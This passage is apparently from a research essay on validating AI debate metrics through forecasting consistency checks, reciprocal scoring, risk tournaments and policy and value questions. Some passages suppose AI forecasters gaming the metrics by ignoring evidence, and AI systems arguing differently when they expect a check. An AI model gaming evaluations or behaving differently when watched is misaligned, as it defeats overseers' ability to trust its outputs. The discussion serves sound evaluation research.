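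A debate study can avoid both problems. The judge gives private forecasts before and after each debate, so nobody has to infer its beliefs from a transcript. Researchers should ask for the starting forecast twice, in separate sessions. They can then use one answer as the prior in the regression and subtract the other from the final forecast to get the update. An error in either answer then affects only one side of the equation, so the slope in the example shrinks by only 4%.

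They will also need many debates. If the priors have the same spread and the updates have a standard deviation of 0.1, a set of 100 debates gives a standard error of 0.04 for the slope. Detecting a slope of 0.04 would take nearly 800 debates.

### Three ways to score zero

*Martingale Score* opens with the example of a stubborn person who refuses to be shown wrong. This person would get a perfect score, because if every update is zero, the slope is zero, no matter how bad the beliefs are or how strong the evidence against them is.

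The same is true of someone who changes their mind at random. If a coin toss decides whether they add or subtract 0.1, the slope is zero because the prior doesn't predict the direction. It is also true of someone who raises every forecast by 0.05. These updates are completely predictable, but the constant β₀ absorbs them, so the slope stays at zero.

The study found that beliefs moved much less in debates than with chain of thought, so some debate scores on forecasts may be low because the judge hardly updated its beliefs. Anyone who reports the score should also report the average size of the updates and the constant. Chang and Chang's test, which removes evidence from the record, would also show whether the judge responds to evidence at all.

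### Inconsistency as a losing bet

Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to the probability it gives that event. It gives a probability of 0.60 that a Democrat will win and, in a separate conversation, 0.50 that a Democrat will not win. A bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the bettor makes 10 cents whoever wins. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists if and only if a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability.

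Conditional probabilities give rise to a less obvious version. Suppose the forecaster says:

- 0.50 that a Democrat will win;
- 0.40 that Congress will raise the inheritance tax if a Democrat wins;
- 0.30 that both will happen.

The third number should be 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. To exploit the mistake, the bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on both events for 30 cents. The bettor then buys a 40-cent ticket on the tax rise, with a refund if no Democrat wins, and spends 20 cents on four tenths of a ticket on the Democrat. The bettor has spent 30 cents overall.

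| Outcome | Tax ticket | Part ticket on the Democrat | Ticket on both events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat wins, tax rises | $1.00 | $0.40 | −$1.00 | $0.40 |
| Democrat wins, tax doesn't rise | $0 | $0.40 | $0 | $0.40 |
| Democrat loses | $0.40 (refund) | $0 | $0 | $0.40 |

The bettor gets back 40 cents in every case, for a certain profit of 10 cents.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a guaranteed profit of this kind to measure inconsistency. The forecaster's prices move as the bettor trades, which keeps the profit finite and gives more weight to errors in probabilities near 0 and 1. A researcher can calculate the measure on the day of the forecast, without knowing how the events turn out.

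### Which checks go with accuracy

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters based on eight models, with and without chain of thought. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. The table shows how strongly forecasters' inconsistency correlated with their Brier scores. A positive number means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The last column, calculated from the definitions, shows whether a forecaster that always answers 0.5 would pass.

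| Check | What must hold | Site questions | News questions | Does 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And | "P and Q" is within the range that P and Q allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | "P or Q" is within the range that P and Q allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
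| And-or | P plus Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | P is the weighted average of P if Q and P if not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P times Q-if-P equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

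Always answering 0.5 passes seven of the checks, not just the three that Paleka and colleagues mention. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have the highest correlations, which suggests why some checks predict better than others. A forecaster can pass the negation check by hedging, or by noticing that two questions are opposites and subtracting one answer from 1 to get the other. To pass the conditional check, it has to give different probabilities to different events and combine them correctly, and a forecaster that can do this is more likely to have some idea of how the events are related.

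These correlations come from at most 15 forecasters, so the combined correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.80. They may also partly reflect general ability, since better models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, and got 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. All ten checks together did only slightly better than that. The conditional check did much better on both sets, but it is the best of ten, so some of its lead may be luck.

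The expected-evidence check is the rule that the debaters' four crux numbers have to satisfy. Satisfying it had almost no relationship with accuracy under this measure, so a debater whose crux numbers are consistent is not necessarily a good forecaster.

### Later models

Several of the 2024 models are now long out of date, and the easiest checks have become less useful for telling good forecasters from bad ones because so many models pass them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did extremely well on two simple checks, one of which is that an event can't be more likely than something it implies.

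In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used a more demanding test. They asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and day. They calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee against each model. It varied from 0.2 cents for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models ranked very similarly on the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the returns in their training data, which would affect the Brier scores, but this is still good evidence that the relationship isn't peculiar to the 2024 models.

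However, Andrews and Sarkar also found that consistency depends heavily on how the researcher asks the questions. In GPT-OSS-120B, the one model they studied in detail, inconsistency rose when the request included an irrelevant remark, such as that the person's phone battery was at 70%. It also rose when the request included a relevant headline about the company, so a forecaster can become less consistent by learning something. When the model was given all 14 questions together, its inconsistency almost disappeared. A debate judge can see every number the debaters have stated, so it may appear consistent just by copying them. Researchers using these checks on a judge should put each related question to a separate copy of the judge that has read the same debate.

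### Making forecasts consistent

If consistency causes accuracy, correcting inconsistent forecasts should make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini on the news questions. For each question, they generated a related one, such as its negation, and replaced the original forecast with the one the bettor's trades would produce. They repeated this up to four times. The Brier score was 0.185 before any adjustment.

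| Adjusted to satisfy | Inconsistency on that check, before and after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.173 |

The adjustment made the forecasts more consistent on the chosen check in all three cases. Adjusting for negation, however, made them less accurate and raised the inconsistency on the conditional check from 0.062 to 0.131. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well without forecasting better.

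This is consistent with the betting argument, which guarantees that the bettor's corrected probabilities will have a better total score over all the related questions, whatever happens, but not a better score on each one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A forecaster says 0.40 that a candidate will win by at least 1% and 0.50 that the same candidate will win by at least 5%, although the second can't be more likely than the first. The smallest correction changes both to 0.45. If the true chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025, but the first forecast, which was exactly right, is now 0.05 too high.

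Averaging a model's answers to a question and its negation may hurt accuracy, because the model may forecast worse on the negated form. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on their original questions and 0.176 on the negated versions. But enforcing consistency doesn't always have the same effect. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), forcing a model's probabilities to be consistent raised its accuracy on statements paired with their negations from 53% to 61%, and lowered it on pairs of paraphrases from 50% to 47%. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern.

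Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of correcting GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. The most successful method used a smaller model, trained on resolved questions, to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions and then revise all the forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency (probabilities that should add up to 1) |
|---|---|---|
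| Smallest correction that removes all inconsistency | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, with no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

Two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but neither improved them as much as averaging ten attempts did, and one made them worse. Removing the reward for consistency did not significantly change the trained model's accuracy, but removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The improvement apparently came from weighing the evidence behind the forecasts, and greater consistency was partly a by-product.

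Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to forecast and ran Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks before and after. Overall inconsistency fell by 15%, and by 75% on the "and" check, but it rose by 46% on negation. Most people would think of the negation check first, but it is probably one of the worst to rely on.

### A forecaster that passes everything and knows nothing

Using the conditional check instead would catch a forecaster that always answers 0.5, but not a slightly more careful one that treats every basic event as the toss of a fair coin, independent of all the others. This forecaster gives 0.5 to a Democratic win, 0.5 to a tax rise whether or not a Democrat wins, 0.25 to both and 0.75 to at least one. These numbers satisfy all ten checks, and no bettor can make a guaranteed profit from them. But the forecaster uses no information about elections or taxes, and its Brier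 score on basic events is 0.25.

If this forecaster judges a set of debates and ignores all of them, its updates are always zero. Its starting forecasts still differ between questions, since some questions combine two events. Its Martingale Score is therefore zero, so it gets the best possible result on both metrics. Andrews and Sarkar describe an even worse forecaster, equally consistent, that is certain of one particular future, such as every stock rising by exactly 150%. If it never updates, its Martingale Score is also perfect.

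Real models don't currently behave like this, which is why the correlations exist. A model trained to score well on these metrics might start to, since ignoring the evidence and multiplying coin-toss probabilities is much easier than forecasting. Researchers can guard against this by including the coin-toss forecaster in their study as a control. If it scores highest, they need to pair the metric with a test that the coin-toss forecaster would fail, such as Chang and Chang's evidence-removal test.

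Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25. They did this to avoid inflating the correlations, because models that forecast badly also tended to be inconsistent. Their results therefore apply to forecasters already known to be better than guessing. On questions that never resolve, nobody can calculate a Brier score to remove forecasters that are no better than guessing.

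The longer-term questions will provide a further test. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar measured one model's consistency on stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. Once the 2028 questions resolve, researchers can check whether the models that were most consistent in 2024 were also the most accurate over four years, a longer gap than any correlation so far has covered.

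## Carrying a validated metric over to policy questions

Suppose crux engagement passes its test, and debates with more of it lead to better forecasts. A city council is arguing about a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. Two AI debates on the charge reached opposite conclusions, and the council wants to know whether to trust the one with the higher engagement score.

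That depends on what the debates were about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on public arguments about AI risk, sorts disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The same categories apply to the charge.

| Kind of premise | Example | What people will eventually learn | Would the metric's record on forecasts apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Does "congestion" mean slow journeys or unpredictable ones? | Nothing, but the sides can agree on a meaning | There is nothing to forecast |
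| Factual | How fast will traffic move a year after the charge begins? | The speed, if the council goes ahead | Yes, with the usual caution about new subjects |
| Causal | How much faster will that be than without the charge? | At best an estimate | Only if the metric also works on measured effects |
| Moral | How much should faster journeys count against the cost to low-paid drivers? | Nothing | Not without a further argument |

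The causal premise matters most to the council. If the average speed rises from 12 to 14 km/h after the charge begins, the charge may be the reason, but higher fuel prices or the end of some roadworks could also explain it. Researchers can compare the city with similar ones that have no charge, but the two sides will probably argue about which cities are similar.

A single score for the whole debate hides these differences. Suppose the crux about traffic speed has a weight of 0.4, and the cruxes about the effect on shops and about fairness have 0.3 each. A debate that covers speed and shops scores 0.7, and so does one that covers speed and fairness. The metric's record on forecasts applies to more of the first score than the second, so the researchers should report a separate score for each kind of premise. They also need another way to set the weights, because value of information requires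 a main event with a probability, and "Should the council introduce the charge?" isn't an event. They could ask how far the answer to each sub-question would move a debater's support for the charge on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Why forecasts conditional on adoption don't measure the effect

We could ask for two forecasts of the speed next year, one if the council adopts the charge and one if it doesn't. Whichever way the council decides, one of the forecasts will resolve. But the difference between them isn't the effect of the charge, even if both are perfect.

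*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government is more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster can expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they are sure that mandates save lives.

Suppose traffic next year is equally likely to be heavy or light, and the charge would raise the average speed by 2 km/h either way. The council is more likely to introduce the charge if traffic is heavy.

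| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with the charge | 12 km/h | 18 km/h |
| Speed without the charge | 10 km/h | 16 km/h |
| Chance that the council adopts it | 80% | 20% |

If the council adopts the charge, there is an 80% chance that traffic is heavy, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 18 = 13.2 km/h. If it doesn't, the correct forecast is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 16 = 14.8 km/h. Subtracting one from the other makes the charge appear to slow traffic by 1.6 km/h.

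This is a problem for validation as well as for the council. A metric could pass validation on conditional questions, which looked like the closest match to a real policy choice, by picking out debates that correctly predict when councils act. Those debates may be no better than others at working out what the charge does.

Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then can't infer anything about traffic from the policy's adoption, so their forecast is the average of 12 and 18, or 15 km/h. Karger and colleagues compare this with a forecast of what will happen as things stand. In the example, that forecast is 14 km/h because there is an even chance that the council will adopt the charge anyway, so the difference is only half of the true effect. They note that a third forecast, which assumes that the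 policy doesn't take effect, would separate the policy's effect from the chance of adoption. Here it would be 13 km/h, which gives the correct effect of 2 km/h.

The council won't suddenly impose the charge for no reason, so the imagined situation never occurs and nobody can score these forecasts against an outcome. Organisers who want to reward careful answers need something else to compare them with.

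### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit forecasters with excellent records, divide them into two teams that don't communicate, and pay each person more the closer they come to the other team's median forecast. Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that resolve and then applied it to questions that never will, which makes it the fullest precedent for the two claims behind validating a debate metric. Unlike a process metric, reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasters, so the results don't show that people with better reciprocal scores are more accurate.

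An example with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, illustrates the incentives. They must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all three say zero, they win, and nobody can do better by changing their answer alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if they all give either of the other two answers.

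Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy ones by assuming that Anna always does the serious work and that the other two know somebody will. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

This argument shows that people will report what careful forecasters would say, but not that careful forecasters are right. If every serious model of a congestion charge ignores the drivers who come back once the roads clear, everyone will be paid even though both teams overestimate how much the charge reduces traffic.

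In a more formal version, each forecaster receives a noisy signal of the truth. Forecasters lose α times the squared distance between their forecast and the truth, and π times the squared distance between their forecast and the average forecast. The best forecast is then:

f = (α × expected truth + π × expected average forecast) / (α + π)

The model assumes that the signals are independent and unbiased, and that nobody knows anything else about the answer. Each forecaster's own signal is then her best guess at both the truth and the average, so she does best by reporting it. But a forecaster may believe that the charge will raise speeds by 2 km/h and expect everyone else to say 3. If she gives matching the average, which wins the prize, four times as much weight as being right, her best answer is (2 + 4 × 3)/5 = 2.8.

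Karger and colleagues try to prevent this by choosing forecasters whom nobody would expect to be biased, and by using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering some fact, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. Large teams work less well for specialist knowledge. If each person's chance is 1%, the team will miss the fact 61% of the time. Someone on the other team who knows it also has a reason to leave it out.

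### The test on questions that resolved

In Study 1, people recruited online in early June 2021 forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity, they gave five estimates, ranging from the 5th to the 95th percentile of what they expected. Karger and colleagues randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first could win $100 prizes for being closest to the outcomes, and the second for being closest to a panel of superforecasters. The third could win only by lottery. The analysis covers 1,284 people, plus 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions.

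The scores below are squared errors, measured in standard deviations of the lottery group's scores. Lower is better.

| Group | People | Middle forecast, median score | Middle forecast, mean score | All five forecasts, median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.18 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.51 |
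| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.82 |

The main preregistered test compared the middle forecasts. The group scored against the panel did better than the lottery group (p = 0.001) and did not differ significantly from the group scored against outcomes (p = 0.40). Karger and colleagues conclude that the two scoring methods are equally accurate.

A p-value of 0.40 doesn't establish that reciprocal scoring works as well as scoring against outcomes. The median scores are almost identical, but by a rough calculation, the group scored against the panel did worse by 0.06 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.19. Scoring people against outcomes improved the mean by only 0.18 compared with the lottery, so the data are compatible with reciprocal scoring losing none of that benefit or all of it.

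To show that a method is good enough, researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, then check that the interval rules out a larger one. If they accepted a loss of half the benefit, they would need about 1,850 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this, assuming there is really no loss. More people wouldn't make up for having only ten questions, half of them about COVID-19 and all resolved on the same day.

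On the secondary measure, which uses all five forecasts, the group scored against the panel did worse than the group scored against outcomes (p = 0.03). The measure adds up the squared distance of each forecast from the outcome, so people can improve their expected score by moving their five forecasts closer together, whatever they believe. The typical range was wider in the group scored against the panel on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, so part of that group's worse score may come from reporting more uncertainty.

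The larger problem for the two-step argument is that the panel was competing to be closest to the outcomes. Study 1 therefore shows that people forecast fairly well when they try to predict experts who are trying to predict reality. A policy question has no outcome to predict, so the experts would only be trying to predict each other.

### The application to COVID-19 policies

In Study 2, two teams totalling 22 forecasters with strong records spent two weeks in August 2020 predicting US deaths from COVID-19. They forecast the 2020 total as things stood, then the total if the whole country immediately adopted each of 13 options (11 single policies and two bundles). The table shows the baseline and five of the options.

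| Option | Median forecast of deaths in 2020 | Range from 5th to 95th percentile | Median forecast of lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sudden change | 285,000 | 210,157 to 450,000 | |
| Mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order | 236,188 | 199,757 to 315,000 | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 250,000 | 200,000 to 360,000 | 27,500 |
| Federal mask mandate | 255,000 | 205,000 to 364,400 | 20,750 |
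| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 273,000 | 209,821 to 411,000 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion prize for a vaccine | 270,000 | 210,000 to 440,000 | 0 |

The estimates depend on how one summarises the forecasts. For the mask mandate, subtracting the median forecast of deaths with a mandate from the median without one gives 30,000 lives saved, while the median forecast of lives saved is 20,000. For the vaccine prize, the two methods give 15,000 and zero, respectively.

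Karger and colleagues also calculate 95% intervals for the savings, but their method appears to be wrong. They subtract each policy's upper bound from the baseline's upper bound, and do the same for the lower bounds. If the baseline interval were 270,000 to 300,000 and the policy's were 250,000 to 280,000, this would give a saving of exactly 20,000 with no uncertainty. Resampling the forecasters many times and recalculating the saving each time would be better.

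The two teams ranked the options similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. With 13 options, the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 0.95. Karger and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the method gives stable estimates, but both teams could read the same published models and so could share those models' mistakes.

Only the forecasts of deaths under the status quo could be checked against an outcome, and they were much too low. The United States reported almost 379,000 deaths in 2020. For 2021, the median forecast was 110,212 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The forecasts might still rank the policies correctly, but a government that wants to compare lives saved with costs also needs to know how many deaths each policy would prevent. If a policy prevents a fixed share of deaths, the median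 forecast for 2021 understated its benefit by a factor of almost three.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven people said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had thought the other team might be biased, and three had thought it might lack information they had. The theory implies that such departures from honesty can occur, although here they seem to have been modest.

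Finally, Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research on similar policies. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, as the forecasters had judged. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that their version of the order was stricter than most real ones. That may be true, but the ranking is unlikely to fail the comparison if agreement counts as support and disagreement can be attributed to differences in definition. Anyone who validates a debate metric against later policy research should name the studies they will accept, or the rules for choosing them, before the debates begin.

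### The wider proposal

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues extend the idea to other things that nobody can score objectively, such as which explanations are insightful and which questions are worth asking. They call the resulting measures intersubjective metrics and treat them as imperfect substitutes for accuracy. A metric is credible only if it reduces random variation or bias in people's estimates, or helps to predict objective indicators.

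Less variation in a judge's answers is weak evidence that a debate metric is valid, because a judge that always answers 0.5 doesn't vary at all. Bias is hard to recognise on a question with no answer. The remaining test is whether the metric predicts objective indicators, which is the same test used on forecasting questions.

They also suggest a practice called shadowing, in which forecasters who answer a question that will take years to resolve also predict the other team's median. The organisers can check that prediction almost at once. Researchers studying debates could do something similar by having every debate about a distant outcome also produce forecasts of nearer ones. A debate about the charge might cover traffic in three months as well as the number of shops in the centre in ten years. The council could then score the traffic forecast, which comes from the same argument as the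 long-term forecast it has to rely on. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing several early indicators that each correlate strongly with the distant outcome but only weakly with one another, since five measurements of the same traffic would provide little more information than one.

### Accurate forecasters who disagree about the distant future

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows that short-run accuracy may reveal little about a long-run dispute. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants' accuracy on these questions was nearly uncorrelated with their views on each long-run risk, and none of the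 correlations was statistically significant.

The Institute didn't test any process metric, but its finding limits what one could achieve. Even if a metric perfectly identified the most accurate short-run forecasters, giving their views more weight would hardly have changed the group's estimate of the long-run risks, because accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views on average.

Short-run skill could still matter for long-run questions even if forecasters' accuracy doesn't correlate with their opinions. If the skill carried over, accurate forecasters would be closer to the truth, but their opinions would differ from the average in a consistent direction only if the truth were well above or below the average view. If the truth were near the middle, they would cluster more tightly around it without leaning either way, so the spread of their views is worth checking too. The data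 are also limited. With 169 people, a correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.15, and errors in measuring accuracy from only 38 questions could hide a somewhat stronger relationship.

Transfer could also fail between subjects. On four questions about AI progress, specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. On climate technology, specialists were less accurate than superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Specialists expected faster technological change in both subjects, which made them more accurate only on AI. Their accuracy on the AI questions may therefore be a poor reason to trust their greater worry about AI in the long run. Similarly, a metric that gave higher scores to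 arguments for rapid change would look valid if researchers tested it only on AI.

The tournament also gave participants four months to discuss their disagreements and offered incentives for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. People who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to support their existing views when an outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. If so, a metric validated on forecasts that people expect to be scored might work less well on forecasts they don't expect to be scored.

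### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The adversarial collaboration that tested cruxes for AI risk was smaller and more intensive. It brought together 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median forecast of such a catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

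The gap between the medians shrank by 20% in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds, a scale on which a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Even the 8% figure may overstate the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

People can therefore spend weeks on each other's cruxes and still disagree, so convergence can't be used to measure engagement. The study doesn't show that engagement was useless, because Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't score how well each discussion went. The lack of movement also doesn't show whether either side was stubborn, since nobody knows the correct probability. Sometimes opponents make progress without coming closer together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration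 from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. One respondent said the work had shown when each side's intuition was correct.

The cruxes raise a more serious problem for transfer, since even the best would close only about 5% of the gap. Researchers could validate a metric on every near-term question the two groups raised and still leave most of the dispute untested. Much of the disagreement was about timing. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Similarly, opponents and supporters of a congestion charge might agree about traffic next year but disagree about whether employers will have left the centre in twenty years.

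In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far people should trust one side's view of the risk by 2100 if that side turns out to be right about AI in 2030. The same uncertainty applies to a metric validated only on questions that resolve within a year.

### What has to hold, and how to test it

The metric's record would be a good reason to trust its scores on the factual and causal parts of the congestion debate under these conditions:

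- The metric picks out accurate estimates of effects as well as accurate forecasts of outcomes.
- It works in subjects that the researchers didn't use to develop it.
- It still works over longer periods.
- The debaters argue in the same way when they expect no outcome.

No published study appears to have tested a debate metric on any of these, but researchers could test all four.

The last condition is probably the easiest to test. The researchers take ordinary forecasting questions and tell a random half of the debaters that nobody will score their answers. The questions resolve anyway, so the researchers can check whether the metric predicts accuracy equally well in both halves. Training could have taught AI systems to argue differently when they expect a check, even if they don't mind embarrassment as people do.

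To test the metric on new domains, researchers can choose its formula using some domains, such as elections and economics, and see whether it predicts accuracy in one they left out. They should repeat this with each domain in turn. The average result can be misleading, because the metric might work unusually badly in a new domain like the congestion charge.

Suppose the metric's correlation with accuracy gain is 0.25, 0.20, 0.18, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.02 in six domains with 400 independent questions each. The average is 0.15, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.23, so the metric clearly works on average. But the correlations vary more than chance would explain. If the next domain is drawn from the same mixture, its correlation should fall between about −0.03 and 0.33. The council needs this second interval, which includes zero. Testing more domains would help more than adding questions to the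 existing six.

Researchers also shouldn't conclude that a metric transfers because two domains don't differ significantly. That is the same mistake as treating a p-value of 0.40 as proof of equal accuracy. If the correlation were 0.20 in one domain and zero in the other, they would need about 385 questions in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

To compare short with long horizons, researchers could have each debate produce forecasts for one month, one year and three years ahead, and calculate the correlation at each. The correlation will probably fall even if the metric still works, because luck has more time to affect distant outcomes, which weakens the correlation for any predictor. A fairer test is whether the metric's correlation falls faster than that of a simple benchmark, such as the forecaster's past accuracy. The tournament would shorten the wait, because participants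 explained their forecasts in 2022 and another set of questions will resolve in 2030. Researchers could score those explanations now, publish the scores, and compare them with the outcomes in 2030.

### Forecasting the results of policy trials

None of these tests covers questions about a policy's effects. The best available questions for that are probably about the results of randomised trials, in which researchers assign a policy by lottery and measure the difference in outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the city in the earlier traffic example gets the charge. Heavy traffic is then equally likely with or without the charge, so the two conditional forecasts are 15 and 13 km/h, and their difference is the true effect.

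A realistic trial might charge a random half of 2,000 volunteers for driving into the centre and compare their trips with those of the other half. While the results are still unknown, AI systems debate how large the effect will be, and a judge gives an estimate before and after each debate. The researchers can then test whether debates with more crux engagement move the judge's estimate closer to the measured effect.

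A trial's result has its own error. Suppose one debate leads the judge to expect 12% fewer trips and another leads to 9%, and the trial finds 8% with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The second estimate looks better, with a squared error of 1 against 16. But the true effect could easily be 11%, in which case the first debate was closer. On average, the trial's error adds the same amount to both squared errors, 3² = 9 in this case, so it doesn't favour either debate. It does make each trial less informative. Detecting a correlation of 0.16 would take about 300 independent trials even without this noise, and small trials with large standard errors would raise that number.

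The trials also have to resemble the policy. If only 1,000 drivers pay a charge, the roads stay as busy as before, but if everybody pays, traffic thins out and some people who had given up driving return. Debaters could predict the result of the small trial well and still be wrong about the policy, because its effect depends on how drivers respond to one another. Trials that assign the policy to whole towns, such as by introducing a charge in a group of towns in random order, would be a closer match. But few governments would agree to this, so researchers would probably have to validate the metric mostly on smaller trials and use the handful of town-wide ones as a check.

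## Carrying a validated metric over to value questions

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would let doctors prescribe lethal medication to adults who request it and have less than six months to live. Debater A supports the bill because people should be free to decide how their own lives end. Debater B opposes it because some patients would ask under pressure from relatives, and the law should protect them. The crux engagement metric has already passed its tests on forecasting questions, and this debate gets a perfect score on it. The legislators want to know how much weight to give that score.

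Part of the dispute is factual, and forecasts can inform it. A first expects 5 pressured requests in every 1,000, and B expects 100. After discussing the evidence from places with similar laws, both settle on 20. They also come to agree about how often doctors would be wrong about the six months. But A still supports the bill and B still opposes it.

A and B disagree because they weigh two kinds of mistake differently. A thinks one pressured death is as bad as refusing 19 people who chose freely, and B thinks it is as bad as refusing 199. If 20 of 1,000 requests are pressured, the other 980 are free. A considers the 20 pressured deaths as bad as 380 refusals (19 × 20), which is fewer than 980, so A supports the bill. B considers them as bad as 3,980 refusals (199 × 20), which is more than 980, so B opposes it.

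| Pressured requests per 1,000 | A's conclusion | B's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Permit | Permit |
| 20 | Permit | Refuse |
| 100 | Refuse | Refuse |

The facts would settle the practical question if the number were below 5 or above 50. If it is between 5 and 50, A and B can agree on every fact, answer each other on every crux, and still reach opposite conclusions. Some opponents think a doctor should never help someone die. They would reject any such trade-off, so none of these forecasts would change their minds.

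Even the number of pressured requests depends partly on a value judgement. Officials can count the patients who say they don't want to be a burden, but B may see this wish as a form of pressure, while A sees it as the patient's own reason for the request. Chang and Chang recommend identifying the type of claim before testing it, then applying the standard that suits that type. Here, debaters would forecast the count and argue about whether the wish is a form of pressure.

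### Whether there is anything to be accurate about

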